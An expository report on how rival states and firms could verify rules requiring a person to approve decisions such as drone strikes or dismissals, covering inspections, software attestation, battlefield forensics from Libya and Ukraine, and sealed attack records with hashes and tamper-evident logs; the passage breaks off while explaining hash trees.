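# Verifying and enforcing human-decision rules among rival states and firms

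## What does a human-decision rule require, and what would prove it was kept?

A human-decision rule is a law, treaty, contract or pledge under which a person must make or approve a given kind of decision. States and firms have made or proposed such rules for firing weapons, launching nuclear missiles, dismissing workers and approving the next step of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Much of the public argument concerns weapons. Since 2014 diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the treaty's parties gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

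Anyone who relies on such a promise will want verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party keeps a rule. They may also want enforcement, which means acting against a party that breaks the rule or discouraging breaches beforehand. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) explained that between armed states, one that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon could use it against an honest partner, and honest states that fear this have a motive to cheat too. Not every rule needs checking, though. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) noted that states regularly respect the bans on "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. They thought autonomous weapons were a harder case, because the military advantage may be large and the breach easy to hide.

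### One drone, two operating modes

An armed drone with a camera, a radio link and two missiles could have two operating modes, which are software settings that determine whether it waits for a person's command or acts without one. In remote mode, the drone sends video to an operator, who picks a target and orders the shot. In autonomous mode, its onboard computer compares what the sensors detect with stored target descriptions and fires on a match. The airframe, missiles and camera are the same in both modes. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that the conversion could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

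Suppose the owner has promised to use the drone only in remote mode. A rival can photograph the drone and see from the hard points under its wings that it carries weapons. The rival can also observe that a missile hit a truck at ten past two. Neither observation shows whether anyone ordered the shot. Inspecting the software would help little, since the owner could load another version after the inspectors left. In real wars, too, public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

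The rival has separate doubts about what the drone can do and what it did. Definitions of an autonomous weapon system mostly concern the first. The term usually means a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The *Rolling text* (2025) uses similar wording. It is a provisional draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), where the convention's parties discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. In September 2026 the Group's chair told delegates that the words "is capable of" determine what the description covers, and that a system's purpose or primary function does not, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, the two-mode drone is an autonomous weapon system even if its owner only ever uses remote mode.

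The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also counts weapons with both modes as autonomous. But it calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that could fire on its own, but whose owner does not intend it to, might therefore be classified differently under the directive and the chair's definition.

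The choice of definition matters a good deal to a rival, which cannot observe an intention. A capability is at least a fact about the machine, though a software update can change it overnight. A decision happens at a particular time and place and may leave traces. Human-decision rules govern decisions, so verifying them requires evidence about individual attacks.

### How much the person must do

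Rules that sound alike can require very different things of the person. The strictest kind, usually called "human in the loop", requires a person to approve each action. For example, a drone finds a truck and shows it to the operator, and if the operator does nothing, the drone takes no further action.

Under a looser rule, known as "human on the loop", a person supervises the machine and can stop it. The drone selects the truck and fires unless the operator intervenes. The American directive classifies such weapons as "operator-supervised" and requires that their design let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

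Under the loosest rule, a person only sets limits beforehand on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The drone then operates on its own ("human out of the loop"). Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe the problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*: a user who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which specific target it will strike, or when and where.

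Whether a person is approving an attack or only setting limits on it depends on how specific the target is. The Group's chair explained that attacking personnel choose the target when they have themselves identified a particular formation, but not when they specify a category of objects from which the system chooses. The American directive has much the same test, under which a particular flight of enemy aircraft can be a "specific target group" but a model of tank cannot. An order to hit a particular column is therefore a decision about a target, while an order to hit any tank of a certain model in a valley only sets a limit.

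The difference between supervising and setting limits is time. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) described a weapon whose operator may veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and asked whether a human controls it. If the operator has less time than a person needs to look at the picture, the veto exists in name only, and the weapon behaves as if no one were watching.

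The standards now in circulation do not specify how much human judgment or control they require. The Group's draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the American directive for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and campaigners for "meaningful human control". American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision. A state could send out the drone with only limits on it and truthfully say that it had kept its own rule. Two rivals that have signed the same words may have made different promises, and no evidence will settle a dispute over what they promised.

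### Four claims that any proof must cover

Suppose the rivals have settled on the strictest rule, so that a person must approve every strike. The drone's owner then has four claims to prove:

1. A person gave the command.
2. It was the authorised person.
3. That person had the information and the time to decide.
4. No decision that the rule covers went ahead without a person.

Gubrud and Altmann wanted a treaty to make much of this mandatory. They suggested that an operator should have to take an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to start an engagement, and another to select the target if there was any ambiguity about it. They complained that the American definition of target selection at the time did not make clear whether the operator had to move a cursor over the target or could just say "Go". Compliance is harder to prove under a looser rule that requires only supervision,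 because the person's contribution may be a decision not to intervene. The record would then look the same whether the operator had judged the target sound or fallen asleep.

Whether the authorised person gave a command is a separate claim, because someone else could have given it. Gubrud and Altmann required an accountable operator and an accountable commander, who might be the same person. They conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and thought it easier to produce evidence that someone did. A login record, for example, shows whose credentials the console accepted, but a colleague may have been sitting there.

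On information and time, there is wide agreement about what is not enough. Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, starts from the premise that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, without awareness, is not control in any substantive sense. A US delegation to the expert talks, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, similarly granted that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement. But the delegation concluded that automation can itself carry out human judgement, so the button matters less than campaigners think.

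There is less agreement on what is enough. Roff and Moyes wanted the user to have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context, and to act while that information is still relevant. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), from a British group that campaigns on weapons law, turned such conditions into questions for official weapon reviews, including whether the area and period of an attack are narrow enough for a commander to judge its consequences. Gubrud and Altmann went further, requiring that the commander be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data. Read literally, that would rule out infrared images sharpened by software, and many remote operators would fail the test. Whichever standard the parties choose, this is the claim that is false when an approval is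 nominal, meaning that the person who gave it did not weigh the decision.

A good record of one strike can support the claims about command, authority and information for that strike, but no number of good records can show the last claim, that there were no other strikes. A rival with fifty perfect records still does not know whether the drone attacked fifty times or fifty-one. It needs evidence of completeness, meaning that the records include every decision the rule covers, and for that it needs a count of attacks from another source. Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states register all their remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation. This would give the checker a list of weapons to start from, though an owner who wants to cheat could leave a weapon off it.

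### The same claims in an office

The same problem arises outside weapons. A delivery company could use software to score its drivers and draft dismissal letters, having agreed with its workforce that a manager will decide every dismissal. Like the drone, the software has two modes, one that holds each letter until a manager approves it and one that sends letters without approval. The driver receives the same letter in either mode, just as the rival sees the same drone.

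Civilian decisions allow the same degrees of human involvement. A manager might approve each letter, receive a list every morning with the right to strike out names before noon, or only set the score below which letters go out. Cars are another civilian case of supervision. Firlej and Taeihagh described vehicles that drive themselves and return control to the driver on request, and found it still unclear when the driver should take over.

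The four claims also apply to the driver's dismissal. The company would have to show that a manager, not an automatic process, approved it, and that this manager had the power to dismiss and was not a clerk using a shared account. It would also have to show that the manager saw the driver's file and the reasons for the score, with more than a few seconds to read them, and that no other letters went out overnight without anyone looking at them. The same requirements apply to an insurer whose software refuses medical claims, with a doctor in place of the manager and a refusal in place of the letter.

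Completeness is much easier to check for dismissals than for decisions in war, however. The payroll shows everyone who has left, and each dismissed driver knows about the dismissal and has a reason to complain. An outsider can compare the number of departures with the number of approvals.

### Who is checking whom

The relationship between the two parties affects how good the evidence has to be and how much of it anyone can get. A regulator with the legal power to do so can demand a firm's approval logs, question its managers, compare the logs with the payroll and punish false answers. The logs are credible largely because forging them is dangerous. An employee who knows that the letters went out unread can report it to the regulator.

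Rival firms have no such power over each other. If two insurers promise that doctors will review all refusals, neither can search the other's servers, and each has commercial secrets to protect. But both are subject to the same kind of authority, or are at least within reach of courts. They can write the promise into a contract, pay an auditor whom both trust, and sue if the promise is broken.

No authority can compel rival states to give access or punish them for forging records. A treaty organisation gets only the access its members agree to give. Between such states, a log that would satisfy a domestic regulator is therefore only its owner's claim about what happened, even if it is well kept.

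The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to verify, before most such weapons enter service, that tests have shown commanders can exercise appropriate judgement. An official who can demand the test results and discipline subordinates has some reason to believe the results. But a rival sees only the published directive, which also allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when the rival would most like to rely on it.

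Secrecy makes this worse because the evidence has military value. A rival state could use it to fight more effectively, an advantage that a regulator doesn't gain from reading a firm's logs. Altmann expected armed forces to reject software inspection as far too intrusive, and warned that real-time monitoring of attacks would give enemies ways to obtain information useful in combat. Governments also protect such information in negotiations. In the United Nations transcript, Turkey states that nothing in the expert group's final report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

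Misplaced trust is also more dangerous between rival states. A regulator that wrongly trusts an employer can reopen the case, and a court may award the driver compensation. A state that wrongly trusts its rival may discover the mistake during an attack. It therefore has reason to want stronger evidence than a regulator does, although the evidence available to it will usually be weaker.

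## Can inspections or battlefield evidence show whether a weapon waits for a human?

A rival that doubts the owner of the two-mode drone can ask to inspect the drone before it is used, or study its behavior and wreckage in war. Inspection beforehand proves almost nothing about the operating mode. Battlefield evidence is more useful, and in one 2026 case it is quite strong, but it usually shows what a drone could do rather than what it did.

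### What inspectors could count in Europe

Arms inspectors have done well with weapons they could recognise by sight. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It defined a battle tank by features inspectors could measure: an unladen weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres that turns through a full circle. The parties also exchanged photographs of each type, as Altmann noted when he proposed a similar exchange for remotely controlled weapons. An inspector could walk through a depot, compare the vehicles with the photographs and count them.

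Some permitted vehicles resembled the limited ones. The treaty had a separate category for these "look-alikes", which shared a chassis with a troop carrier but had an altered interior that could not carry an infantry squad. An inspector could tell the difference by looking inside, and converting the vehicle back into a troop carrier required a workshop and some time.

A ban on every armed drone could work in much the same way. Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that vehicles without room for a crew are easy to tell from crewed ones, and an inspector can see whether they are built to carry weapons. But by 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann did not expect those countries to give them up. If a rule permits armed drones and forbids only one of their modes, inspectors cannot check compliance by counting drones.

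### Why a visit before use proves so little

Suppose the drone's owner lets inspectors into the hangar anyway. They start with the airframe. If a machine has neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator, it is presumably meant to act alone, as Gubrud explained in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014). But a machine with a radio link may still be able to act without it. The two-mode drone has a radio, so the inspectors can't learn from its airframe whether it waits for a command.

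Inspectors then ask for the software, and the owner refuses, because openness that might reassure a competitor might also expose the owner's weaknesses, as the Washington think tank CNAS noted in 2022. An enemy who knows how the software recognises a tank knows how to disguise one, and an enemy who knows what the drone does when it loses its radio signal knows what jamming will achieve.

If the owner lets inspectors read the software, they still have to understand it. Gubrud warned that even clearly written and well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that an owner may deliberately obscure it. Worse, the permitted version contains nearly everything in the forbidden one. Under the American definitions, a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets by itself, and control the attack after an operator gives the signal. The autonomous version needs the same functions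 and lacks only the check that a signal has arrived.

Inspectors have to search a very large program for any way around the check that makes the weapon wait for a human. It might be a setting that nobody uses in peacetime, or a routine that treats a lost radio link as permission to continue. The part that recognises targets is likely to be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training, and no one can read those numbers like instructions. The inspectors must also establish that the code they are examining is the code inside the drone.

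Even then, the owner can load a different version once the inspectors have gone, which is why Altmann called advance confirmation "virtually impossible". The owner would not need to write the new version from scratch. Ukrainian firms are developing standalone AI software that works on many kinds of drone and handles target recognition and the final approach, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

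The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it on the technology, came to the same view in 2021. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commissioners saw no feasible technical way for states to show one another whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, which the commissioners thought states were unlikely to allow.

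The commissioners opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons and expected any Russian or Chinese commitment to be empty, so they were not neutral. Altmann observed that governments have sometimes used the claim that an agreement can't be verified as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control. But Gubrud and Altmann, who wanted a ban and so had reason to find that inspection would work, agreed with the commissioners on the technical point.

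The two sides drew different conclusions from this problem. Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards, using records that the owner keeps. The NSCAI commissioners opposed a treaty for the time being because of the problem, but did not regard it as permanent. They asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead research into ways of showing that a weapon works as intended without revealing operational details. Their example was a weapon that produces records which others can authenticate and spot-check through challenge inspections, which is similar to Gubrud and Altmann's proposal.

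### Attestation, and what it leaves open

Attestation is a way to check software without reading it on the spot. It is a signed statement by a hardware component about which software a machine is running, and many laptops and servers already support it. The method depends on a hash, a short code computed from data that changes if any part of the data changes and does not reveal the data. For the drone, it could work as follows:

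1. The owner and the inspectors agree on an approved version of the software, and the inspectors keep the hash value that it should produce.
2. The drone's computer contains a security chip with a secret key that is supposed never to leave it. The inspectors hold a matching public key, with which they can check the chip's signature but cannot forge it.
3. When the computer starts, a small fixed program computes the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on. The chip folds each hash into a running value. If R is the running value, C the next program and H the hash function, the new value is H(R ‖ H(C)), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If anyone alters one program or changes the order, the final value comes out different.
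4. The inspectors send the chip a random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip signs the random number together with the running value.
5. The inspectors check the signature and compare the running value with the one they kept.

With a signing chip in the drone, nobody has to hand over the code on the day of the visit. But the owner has the drone for years, along with laboratories and a strong motive to tamper with the chip, and security researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial chips more than once. An owner with the key could sign any statement it liked. Even without the key, it might be able to connect a genuine chip to a second computer elsewhere in the hangar, run the approved software there, and pass off the response as the drone's. Each side would also distrust a chip made in the other's factories.

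A matching hash also proves only that the drone runs the approved version. To find out what that version does, someone has to read the code at least once, which raises the same difficulties as in the hangar. The operating mode may also be set outside the program, in a settings file that the drone loads after starting, and the hash covers that file only if the designers included it.

This problem would shrink if the drone's firing circuit sat behind a small, separate controller that does nothing except wait for an operator's signed command. Inspectors would then need to understand only a short program, and the rest of the drone's software could stay secret. They would also have to check the wiring, since an owner could run a cable around the controller.

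Attestation also covers only the moment when it happens. A drone that passes can restart with different software an hour later. Inspectors could ask for a fresh signature during every flight, but the drone would need a working radio link to send it. Jamming breaks such links, which is one of the main reasons to want a drone that can attack without one.

### One measuring device for two sides

Nuclear disarmament inspectors have faced a similar problem of trust. They want to know that the object in a container really is a warhead, but its radiation can reveal details of the design, which the host must keep secret. From 2007, specialists from Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, worked on this problem in the UK-Norway Initiative. They developed an "information barrier", a gamma-ray detector that compares its reading with an agreed criterion for weapons-grade plutonium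 and shows the inspector only a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear power and the British playing the inspectors. The exercise used a mock warhead and a cobalt source in place of plutonium.

A green lamp is useful evidence only if both sides trust the device. The host worries that the device might store or transmit the secret reading, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. The two teams therefore designed it jointly and kept it simple, so that each could check how it worked. Another common safeguard is to supply several identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes an unused one home to take apart.

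A similar device for drones would have to examine the software and show green if the drone could not fire without a command. Plutonium is easier to check because a detector can measure the proportions of its isotopes, which determine whether it is weapons-grade and which nobody can change quickly. After a green result, the inspectors can seal the container and track it until someone dismantles the warhead. The drone, however, has to go back to its unit, where its owner can load different software. Altmann listed the UK-Norway Initiative as a model for states that would jointly test his recording equipment. It suits that purpose better, since two states could design and examine a recorder together.

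### Signs visible from outside

A rival may not need certainty about every drone. According to *AI Verification* (2021), Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said verification should aim to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By that standard, a dozen drones secretly converted to attack without waiting for a human might not matter, but a converted fleet would. Larger violations also give outsiders more evidence.

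Gubrud and Altmann put most weight on testing, arguing that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would need extensive trials under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. The war in Ukraine supports them only in part. Ukrainian investigators noticed Russian trials, but there was little time to respond. Russia seems to have begun AI-guided test flights of one cheap drone, the Molniya, in May 2026, and one of the drones killed civilians on 6 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* and other accounts of a New York Times investigation. A state at war can also test on the enemy, without a special range. In peacetime, a trial of the autonomous mode over a range looks from a satellite like any other flight.

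Reaction speed is another clue. In a remote strike, video has to reach an operator, who has to look at it, decide, and send a command back. If a truck emerges from a barn and a drone that was already circling dives at it within half a second, no operator can have approved that attack after seeing the truck. To conclude that no human chose the target, an outsider has to know when the drone could first see the truck and rule out that someone had picked it earlier. The owner could also remove this clue by programming the drone to pause for a few seconds before attacking. The drone would lose the faster reactions that Altmann considered probably the strongest military motive for autonomy, but it would keep other benefits, such as resisting jamming and needing fewer operators.

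Those savings in operators are a sign that a weapon may not wait for a human. Altmann suggested looking for swarms that split into more independent groups than anyone could plausibly control. Suppose forty drones hit forty separate targets in one minute, and an operator needs twenty seconds to review and approve each target. Each operator could approve three, so the attack would need fourteen operators, which any army could supply. A thousand drones would need 334, and the owner's claim that humans approved every target becomes hard to believe. The rival cannot count the operators, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, so the sign is useful only for very large attacks.

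A drone that attacks without a radio link may still be under human control. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that receive an operator's commands through fibre-optic cable. Other drones fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch, as cruise missiles have done for decades, and select no target on arrival. Investigators who recover the wreck can rule out a cable, but to rule out preset coordinates they need to know what the software was programmed to detect.

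A powerful onboard processor is weaker evidence still. Ukrainian investigators have linked one module, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, to four Russian weapon families, including an upgraded Shahed drone and a cruise missile. Tom's Hardware gives a starting price of $249, and Nvidia describes the modules as consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups. The module has enough computing power to recognise targets, but a drone may need the same power to navigate. Russia's V2U strike drone, for instance, navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. As jamming spreads, remotely controlled drones are likely to carry such processors too, so investigators will learn less from finding one.

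### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that drones then hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM, as an example of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between the operator and the munition.

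News outlets took this as a possible first, and Live Science ran the headline *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. But the Panel attributed the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or" to autonomous weapons, without saying which had hit what. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link, but they may still have had one at the time. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a law-of-war analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, pointed out that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

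The evidence behind the passage is also thin. The Panel gave one combined list of sources for this part of its account: confidential military contacts, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. It gave no separate source for the sentence about programming. STM denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

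To establish that Turkey had sent weapons to Libya in breach of the embargo, the Panel needed to show only that the Kargu-2 was there, a finding it dated to 27 May 2020. The case is much weaker as evidence about human control. The Panel says the drone can attack without waiting for a human, but the manufacturer disputes this, and the published passage doesn't show which mode any of the drones was using.

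### The V2U

Investigators in Ukraine have been able to examine the weapons themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published a breakdown of the V2U, a drone Russian forces were using around Sumy in the north-east. The service described the drone's key feature as the ability to search for and select targets autonomously using AI, and identified its computer as a Chinese minicomputer built around the Jetson Orin (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025).

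Published accounts differ on whether an operator can fly Russia's V2U drone. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them. But Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a two-way link over the mobile phone network, and UNITED24 Media reported that operators can take manual control through a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. The drones may have come from different batches, since CSIS also found that Russia keeps changing the way it uses them.

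If the V2U has no control link, it can only operate autonomously after launch, so its wreckage shows how it was used in that phase as well as what it could do. If it has a link, it could have operated in either mode, and its parts show only its capability. CSIS also relied on observations of V2Us flying through areas where jamming should have cut off control, picking targets independently and coordinating in groups with the help of visual markings. This behaviour points towards autonomous use, which CSIS called "likely". The capability is well established, and autonomous use is probable for some flights, but nobody has shown it for any particular strike.

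Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as alarming and in restricting the supply of their components. But Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, also found AI-enhanced weapons among the downed Russian drones it examined, according to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database.

### What the Ukrainian side has said about its own drones

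No comparable wreckage analysis has come from the Russian side, and the evidence about Ukrainian drones consists of statements. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test in which drones had authority to select, strike and kill targets without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field systems that can select and engage targets without a person.

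Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware. The site also reported that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

These statements directly address which mode was in use, as wreckage rarely does, but they are the hardest evidence for a rival to use. A developer may be advertising its product, and a former minister may have his own reasons for speaking. Without physical evidence or records, an outsider cannot test a plausible claim that the autonomous mode was in use. A state hiding a treaty breach would also try harder to keep such people quiet.

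### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far is the Molniya strike of 6 July 2026. The drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians.

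Several pieces of evidence suggest that the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about half a dozen, and Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of them emitted any radio traffic. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the aircraft had computing modules but no antennas for remote control, which investigators treated as one indication of autonomy. Investigators could also read the module's memory because the Russians had not encrypted it. The memory contained pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. The drone could recognise propane tanks, among other things. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin.

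Radio silence would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates, but such a drone has no use for the list of target types in the code. This drone never reached the gas station, so no one could observe it turning towards a tank, and the published accounts mention no log of what the software did in its last seconds. Even so, the capability is about as firmly established as wreckage can make it, and there is strong evidence that no person was controlling the drone when it struck.

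Whether it would have broken a human-decision rule is less clear. People had sent the drone to that particular gas station, and the software was to choose the final aim point. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, had no doubt: "Machines are making decisions to strike." A Russian lawyer could answer that a person had chosen the target and the software had only steered the drone to a vulnerable part of it, as the seeker in a homing missile does. On the same forensic evidence, a person made the decision if the rule counts the gas station as the target, but no one did if it counts each propane tank as a target.

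The investigators were also lucky. A drone that reaches its target may destroy its own computer, but this one went off early and left a module they could still read. They also had modules from intact test drones to compare with it. Russia could easily encrypt the memory, and a state that meant to break a treaty it had signed would have a much stronger reason to do so.

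## How can sealed records show afterwards that a person gave the order?

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to work from a wreck because they had no Russian records of the attack. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed that a treaty require the owner of a remotely controlled weapon to record every attack as it happens and to seal the record so that any later change would show. The owner would keep the records, while an international body would hold only the seals and, after some months, ask to see some of the matching records. As Altmann pointed out in 2024, armed forces already routinely record their remote-control attacks, so the scheme would add little more than software to make the seals and boxes to store them.

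### Hashes, signatures and time stamps

The seal is a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The essay *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains how this lets someone commit to a file before revealing it. If the drone's owner hands over the hash of a video today, it cannot submit a different video next year, because the hashes would not match. Until the owner releases the video, nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

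Hash functions do wear out. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to produce two messages with the same SHA-1 hash. Rivals may also disagree about which function to use, since each may fear that the other's favourite has a hidden weakness. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, dealt with this in a proposed US-Russian system by using both countries' functions and joining the results:

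H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x)

To swap one record for another, a cheat would need a second record that matches the first under both functions. Joining the functions helps less with secrecy, because the joined code would leak anything about x that either function leaked.

Short records need extra protection. If the owner seals only the words "no attack", a rival can hash the same words and recognise the result. The owner therefore adds a secret random number to the record before hashing, and reveals both if someone later asks for the record. Gubrud and Altmann's records would be safe without the number, because nobody could guess minutes of video.

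A digital signature, like the one from the drone's security chip, shows which key signed a piece of data. If a commander's key signs an order to attack one truck, that signature is not valid on an order to attack another truck. But the commander may have lent the key to someone else.

The owner controls its own clocks, so a date it writes into its own file proves little. A better time stamp comes from an outsider who receives the file's hash, notes the time and signs both. This proves that the file existed by then, though not how long it had existed. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, uses outside time stamps to limit the damage from stolen keys. A thief can write any date into a record but cannot change the time at which an independent log received it.

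### One strike, from the order to the audit

In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the owner of the two-mode drone registers it with the treaty organisation. Inspectors check two "glass boxes", one on the operator's console and one on the drone. Their hardware and software are public, so neither side has to fear hidden functions. The operator and the commander each have a physical key with an identity code, and the weapon does not work without these keys. A strike might then go like this:

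1. At 14:09:50 the operator selects a truck on her screen, and at 14:10:05 she orders the shot. The console's glass box notes the time of the order.
2. At 14:10:06 the missile leaves the drone. The drone's glass box detects the launch and notes the time by its own clock.
3. The console saves a file with the video she saw, the commands she gave, both identity codes and a camera view of her hands on the controls. The glass box stores the file's hash beside the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann called this pair a "use of force identifier".
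4. The console sends the identifier to the drone by radio, and the drone's glass box stores it. The box also stores a hash of the drone's own data from the attack.
5. On their next visit, the inspectors copy the contents of both boxes. The video and the other data stay with the owner.
6. Months later, when the strike no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the record. The owner hands over the file and the inspectors compute its hash. If it matches the stored one, they watch the video.

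The order has to come before the launch. If the drone's box had recorded the launch at 14:10:04, the command could not have caused it, and the inspectors would suspect that the drone had fired by itself and that someone had approved the shot afterwards. When the command and the launch are only a second apart, the clocks must agree to a fraction of a second. An owner who shifted one clock by two seconds could make a late approval look like an order. Even with accurate clocks, the times show only that the command came first, and the drone might have fired at that moment anyway. The stored identifier is further evidence, because it shows that this drone and this console were in contact at about the time of the attack.

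An owner who broke into a box could rewrite the identifiers recorded since the inspectors' last visit, but not those the inspectors had already copied. Engineers call this "forward integrity", meaning that the protection covers events from before the log's keeper turned dishonest. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* aimed for stronger protection, with a log whose keeper has to prove to auditors that it is behaving correctly. Altmann suggested that consoles could send their hashes to a national server, from which the organisation would download them over a secure channel. Frequent downloads would leave a cheat less time to alter the records before they were copied.

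### When the weapon is destroyed or the link fails

Many of the drones now in use explode on their target, which would destroy a glass box on board. Altmann proposed that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This saves the record but loses much of the value of having two boxes, because inspectors have to trust a single station that the owner controls all year. Altmann wrote that researchers still had to work out the rules for such weapons.

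If a jammer cuts the link to a drone, the console's record can show that a person ordered an attack but not what the drone hit. Suppose an operator orders a drone to dive at a truck at 14:10:05, and the link is cut five seconds later. The drone steers by its own camera and hits something at 14:10:25, but the record ends at 14:10:10. It would look the same if the drone lost sight of the truck behind a barn and then hit a bus. A rule may let software follow a target that a person has selected, and the owner might then have to prove only the order. But to know that the drone hit what the operator chose, inspectors need evidence from the ground, such as a burnt truck in the right place.

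For the drone that fires missiles, the risk is a false alarm. The console sends the identifier only after the launch, so if the link fails before it arrives, the drone's box records a launch without an identifier, just as it would after an autonomous attack. The console could instead send a short signed code with the order, and the drone's box could store it before the missile leaves. A launch without a code would then be much stronger evidence that no order had arrived.

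An owner could still blame jamming for every gap in the records. Perry's warhead system has a procedure for such excuses. In one example, a blizzard delays a Russian train carrying a warhead by 24 hours, so the journey takes longer than the treaty allows. Russia marks the entry as an exception and gives the reason, and the United States either accepts it or calls for a joint commission to investigate. With drones, the other side may be well placed to judge the excuse, because it probably did the jamming.

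### One record among a million

Over the life of a treaty the organisation might collect hashes for a million attacks. It would need to know that a given record is on the list and that nobody has changed the list since. Website security has a working model. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached a bank's real site, for example, but the companies that issue certificates sometimes issue one to the wrong party. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs in which the bank can look for certificates it never requested.

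Such a log is a hash tree. With sixteen records, the log's operator hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves eight. Three more rounds leave four, two and finally one top hash. Each step uses the same rule:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

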